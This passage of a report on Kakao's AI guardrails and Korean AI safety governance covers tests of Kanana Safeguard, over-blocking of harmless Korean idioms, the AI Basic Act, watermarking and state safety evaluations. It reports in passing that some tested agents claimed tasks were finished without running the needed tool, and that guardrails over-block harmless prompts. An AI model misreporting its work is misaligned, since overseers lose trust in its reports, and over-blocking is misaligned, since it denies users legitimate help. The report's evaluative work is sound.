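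Samsung SDS designed these attacks and had trained its filter on 60 types of attack, so the test probably favoured its own product and may overstate how often sophisticated attacks defeat Kakao's models. But 99.7 percent is too high for bias alone to explain, and it suggests that Kakao was wrong to consider detecting attacks a simpler judgment. The model's small size can't be the whole explanation, because Samsung SDS's filter is about as small. The data Kakao trained its model on probably matters more.

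### Addictive rice rolls and killer smiles

*Mayak gimbap*, literally "drug gimbap", is a popular snack of rice rolled in seaweed, supposedly so tasty that it is addictive. *Salin miso*, "murder smile", is a compliment. A guardrail that blocks a request for a good *mayak gimbap* restaurant has misclassified a question about food as one about drugs.

MarkrAI gives these two examples on the model card for K-SafeGuard, which Featherless' *MarkrAI/ksafeguard-8b* (2026) dates to 3 July 2026. MarkrAI complains that most existing Korean guardrails were trained on translated English data and therefore often block harmless idioms. It doesn't name Kakao, and it built K-SafeGuard on one of Kakao's Kanana 1.5 models.

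The explanation only partly fits Kakao's models. Translation played a large role in the Prompt model's data, but Kakao says it created most of the series' data itself, in Korean. Kanana Safeguard still blocked harmless prompts. On MarkrAI's test for unnecessary blocking, its F1 was 0.745, almost the same as Llama Guard 3's 0.742, while K-SafeGuard reached 0.917. K-SafeGuard wrongly flagged 12.4 percent of the harmless prompts and the next best model 31.4 percent, so Kanana Safeguard must have flagged at least 31.4 percent.

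MarkrAI wrote the test and trained its model to avoid this mistake, so it was likely to win. Kakao's near tie with an American model is harder to dismiss, because Korean nuance was the main reason Kakao gave for making its own data. Mozilla.ai found a similar weakness in what appear to be English tests. Kakao's model flagged 49 percent of the harmless prompts in one set and 59 percent in another. Those prompts all sound dangerous, so the rates in normal use would be much lower. Still, the results in two languages suggest that the model reacts too strongly to alarming words. Kakao could remedy this fairly easily by adding many more harmless idioms to the training data.

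### The open release and its users

Kakao released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets developers change them, redistribute them and use them commercially. The company described this as the first open release of such models by a Korean company. Kim said Kakao did so because AI ethics and safety had drawn attention in Korea and abroad. In its technical account, Kakao also calls AI safety a public value that doesn't belong to any one company.

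The release also let Samsung SDS, KT and MarkrAI publish unflattering results without asking Kakao. Few of the weaknesses described above would otherwise be public.

Kakao promised consistent updates. Its strategy depends on them because it put precision first and recall was supposed to improve after launch. In 2026, MarkrAI and Mozilla.ai were still testing the harmful-content model under its original name.

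Other developers have made the models easier to use. Mozilla.ai's library supports the harmful-content model and Siren, but not the Prompt model. The group OpenLLM-Korea republished the harmful-content model in July 2025, according to Featherless' *OpenLLM-Korea/kanana-safeguard-8b* (2025). TensorBlock's *kakaocorp/kanana-safeguard-8b* offers compressed versions, including a recommended one of 4.9 gigabytes. The original needs about 16 gigabytes of graphics memory in Samsung SDS's measurement, so compression lets the model run on an ordinary gaming computer. TensorBlock's page showed 134 downloads in a month. These downloads and copies are evidence of interest among developers, but they don't show that any company is using the model to protect real users.

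## Law, outside checks and the division of responsibility in Korea

No law required Kakao to publish its guardrail models or other companies to test them. Voluntary checking works while companies are willing, but it does not settle what Kakao must do or who else can check its work.

A company knows its services best and can fix them fastest, but it also earns money by launching them. The state can compel a company to act, but it usually learns about a problem later than the company does. An outside tester has less reason to flatter the product but needs access to the model. In *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙*, the national AI ethics principles of 21 August 2026, South Korea's ministries jointly wrote that no single party could easily solve AI's problems alone, but this doesn't settle who must do what.

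### Kakao's duties under the AI Basic Act

South Korea enacted its AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Both dates appear at the top of the official text, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The government promulgated an amended version on 20 January 2026. Article 12 of that version covers the AI Safety Institute, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's contents list (2026).

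The duties fall on "AI business operators". According to the law firm Shin & Kim in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), these include companies that develop AI and companies that build services on someone else's AI. Kakao does both, since it develops Kanana and offers ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk. A person who only uses an AI tool to make a video counts as a user.

Operators must tell people in advance that a service uses generative AI and label its output. The labelling rule depends on where the output goes, as The Asia Business Daily explained in *"We Complied"... Mandatory Watermarking Under the 'AI Framework Act'*. A notice on the screen or a logo is enough for content that stays inside a chatbot or game, but content that leaves the service needs a watermark. Operators must clearly mark deepfakes that people could mistake for reality.

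The Act also requires operators to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. This duty covers only systems whose training computation reaches a threshold, which the enforcement decree sets at 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1/500 of the threshold. Kakao's small Kanana-2 models are therefore almost certainly exempt, and Kakao tests them by choice.

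Even the labelling duty had little force in 2026. The government granted a grace period of at least a year, during which it investigates only exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. A ministry official told the newspaper that the Act imposes "only the minimum necessary obligations".

### A visible logo and an invisible watermark

In his October 2026 talk, Kim said that Kakao had given its staff an AI transparency guideline to coincide with the Act. It stresses advance notice and labelling, the two duties that apply most directly to Kakao's products. 박's report on the talk gives no further detail, so it is unclear whether the guideline requires more than the law does.

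Kakao's main example is Kanana Template, the feature that makes videos from KakaoTalk photos. Kakao has put a "kanana" logo in the lower right corner of these videos since around the time the Act took effect, and since September 2026 it has also added SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. SynthID makes slight changes to an image or video that people can't see. Detection software can use these changes to identify the content as AI-generated, even if someone has edited it.

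Kakao had announced the partnership on 20 May 2026 in *Kakao Partners with Google DeepMind to Strengthen AI Content Transparency* (Kakao, 2026), describing it as the first use of SynthID in Asia. Kim said in the release that transparency was becoming more important as AI entered everyday life, and promised further work with Google on responsible AI. Kakao also said in the release that the watermark goes "beyond legal obligations", but this was not part of Kim's statement.

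The claim is plausible, since Kakao already had a visible logo. Suppose a teenager makes a video from a classmate's photo, crops out the logo and posts the result elsewhere. The Act doesn't require the teenager to label the video. A platform or investigator with the detection software could still identify it as AI-made, but ordinary viewers couldn't, so Kakao is right to keep the logo as well. Neither mark shows whether the classmate agreed to the video.

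Kakao had already put an invisible watermark on images from its older model Karlo in March 2024, ahead of a general election, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Introduces Watermark on AI-Generated Images Ahead of General Election*. Kakao also planned to use SynthID on its current image model, Kanana-Kollage, from the second half of 2026, but in October Kim mentioned only Kanana Template.

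### The council meeting of 27 August 2026

In August 2026, Kim briefed a council run by the regulator, the Korea Media and Communications Commission. The commission has run this kind of forum since 2021 and narrowed its focus to AI services in 2024. The current council has 35 members and started work in May 2026. The August meeting was its second.

박's report on the meeting summarises Kim's presentation without quoting him. Kakao explained guardrails and gave its views on how companies could strengthen their own safeguards and work together across the industry. In the discussion that followed, participants assumed that technology alone wouldn't protect users and debated how to divide the work between government and companies. One option was to encourage companies to act voluntarily, with government support. The report doesn't attribute this idea to Kim or anyone else.

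Lee Seong-yeop, the council member who chaired the discussion, wanted lawmakers to draw on it when they write user protection rules, so that the rules work in practice. Shin Young-kyu, who heads the commission's user policy bureau, said that untrustworthy AI could create distrust and hold back the whole industry. He therefore wanted the state to both promote the technology and require safeguards, and promised legal, technical and institutional support.

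Kim has not directly argued for or against regulation in his reported remarks. His presentation is consistent with either position, because a company can show a regulator its filter either to argue that a law is unnecessary or to help officials write a workable one.

### What the Korea AI Safety Institute has tested

The Korea AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of a state-funded electronics research institute. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told The Asia Business Daily in January 2025 that he would work with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao to build a system for managing AI risks. He also said in the interview, titled *AI Safety Research Director*, that the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential.

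Kakao was the first exception. On 29 December 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT published the results of the state's first safety evaluation of an AI model, which tested Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The institute ran the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association. Kanana scored higher on various safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both rivals were well over a year old, and Llama 3.1 had also come last of the four models in the AssurAI paper. The result is respectable, but it doesn't show how Kanana compared with the best models of late 2025.

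The institute published little about other companies' models. In May 2026 it listed 42 models it had evaluated over 16 months, giving their names and the subjects of the tests but no scores. In June it released its first detailed report, on joint tests with Singapore of whether AI agents leak sensitive data. Some agents did their tasks well but handled data carelessly, and some reported a job as finished without running the necessary tool. The models appear in the report as A, B and C. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) quotes the director's promise to publish as much as possible from then on, unless the company concerned refuses.

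None of the 42 evaluations took place before a model's release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that South Korea had no legal or institutional way for the state to receive a model before release. In the United States, five large developers were already taking part in pre-launch government tests.

Kakao agreed to open such a channel voluntarily on 28 September 2026, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. 고 (2026), in *카카오-AI안전연, AI 안전성 평가 체계 구축 MOU 체결*, describes a plan with three stages:

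1. The institute evaluates Kakao's language models before and after release.
2. The tests expand to agents and to models that also handle material such as images.
3. The partners develop evaluation tools together.

Kakao provides the models, agents and computing infrastructure, while the institute runs the tests and improves the methods. They review the results together. Kim Se-woong, who leads Kakao's AI Synergy unit and chairs its ethics subcommittee, represented Kakao at the signing. Kim Kyung-hoon discussed the agreement in his conference talk two weeks later, saying that joint evaluation of Kakao's AI services and technology was under way and would make the results more trustworthy. Neither the announcement nor the report on his talk names a model tested under the agreement or gives a score.

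In an interview on 19 November, the director said the institute had taken part in evaluations at Kakao and the National Assembly before they deployed AI. *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026) gives no details of the Kakao evaluation. The director, whose views on agents were close to Kim Kyung-hoon's, wanted a separate AI to monitor what an agent does and a person to approve any step that deletes important files or spends money.

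### Self-testing and outside testing

Kakao can test its models far more often than an outside body can. If a developer changes a chatbot's instructions, the company can rerun its tests the same day, before any user sees the new version. It also knows which of its services teenagers use and what people complain about. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* focuses on risks that need management at the national level, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. A model could pass a test for those risks and still respond badly to a lonely fourteen-year-old.

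The director accepts that the institute can't do all the testing and wants specialist companies to take over particular fields. Testing agents makes the shortage of testing capacity worse, because evaluators must watch a system use several tools over a long task, often many times.

The main argument for outside testing is about incentives, since an outside body doesn't have to delay a launch of its own if a model fails. It can also apply the same test to Kakao and Naver. Developers tend to overlook problems they didn't think of during design, and an outside tester may find them quickly.

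The institute has limits as an outside check, however. The ministry that published Kanana's good scores also promotes the country's AI industry, so it has some interest in seeing a Korean model beat foreign ones. Kakao takes part in reviewing the results, which can help correct errors, but 고's account of the agreement doesn't cover who decides whether to publish bad ones. The institute supplies evidence to companies and the government but has no power to approve or stop a launch. The director named access to unreleased models as an unsolved problem, because companies don't automatically let testers in.

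Kakao and Naver now combine their own tests with outside checks, as 유 reported in October 2026. This is sensible if the outside checks cover the riskiest services and take place early enough to delay a launch. The institute would gain more credibility by publishing a poor score for a Kakao model than by publishing another favorable comparison with an old version of Llama.

### Partners and pledges

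Kakao also supplies its safety tools to other organisations. On 25 June 2026 it signed an agreement with kt cloud, which runs data centres and cloud services. Kakao will first put Kanana Safeguard, its model evaluation system and a red-teaming system on kt cloud's platform. Red-teaming means attacking an AI service to find its weaknesses. The companies will then test the tools with real customers and later build one platform for managing them, according to *Kakao Signs MOU with KT Cloud to Build a Safe AI Ecosystem* (Kakao, 2026). Kakao also said there that Kanana Safeguard already runs in its main AI services, which is better evidence of real use than download counts.

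kt cloud will first use the guardrail in RAG Suite 2.0, a product for public-sector customers that lets an AI search documents before it answers. kt cloud expects the partnership to help public bodies and financial firms meet their security requirements (김, 2026, *kt클라우드-카카오, 안전한 공공·금융 AI 만든다*). The choice modestly endorses Kakao's model, because kt cloud belongs to KT, whose own guardrail had beaten Kakao's in KT's tests. The partnership also divides responsibility further. If an agency's assistant gives a citizen harmful advice, the cause could be Kakao's filter, kt cloud's settings or the agency's documents, and the published summaries of the agreement don't explain who would be responsible. Kim Se-woong again represented Kakao, and neither company mentioned Kim Kyung-hoon.

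Other colleagues represented Kakao at two United Nations forums in late 2024. Ha Jin-hwa presented the new principle on user autonomy in Geneva in November, according to Kakao's announcement at the time. Jeong Jae-kwan, Kakao's head of technology ethics, spoke at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh on 18 December. Kakao's own release, *Kakao Highlights Public Contribution Efforts and Commitment to Technology Ethics at UN Forum* (2024), quotes Yun Hye-seon, the law professor who moderated that session, praising the company for regulating itself "ahead of government intervention". Neither announcement lists Kim Kyung-hoon as a speaker.

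Kim has a closer link to the AI Alliance because, according to Kakao, his team takes part in its trust and safety group. Kakao's account doesn't describe what he personally did there.

Companies made two sets of promises around the time of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Kakao joined one of them, the AI Seoul Corporate Pledge, with Samsung Electronics, Naver, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research. The six companies later reported on their risk management plans, research and internal governance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"*. No published account connects Kim with the pledge.

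Naver and Samsung are among the 16 signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced, but Kakao is not. The signatories promised to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Kakao's small models would probably not have qualified. The commitments may still help explain why Naver's framework includes conditions for withholding a system while Kakao's public description has none.
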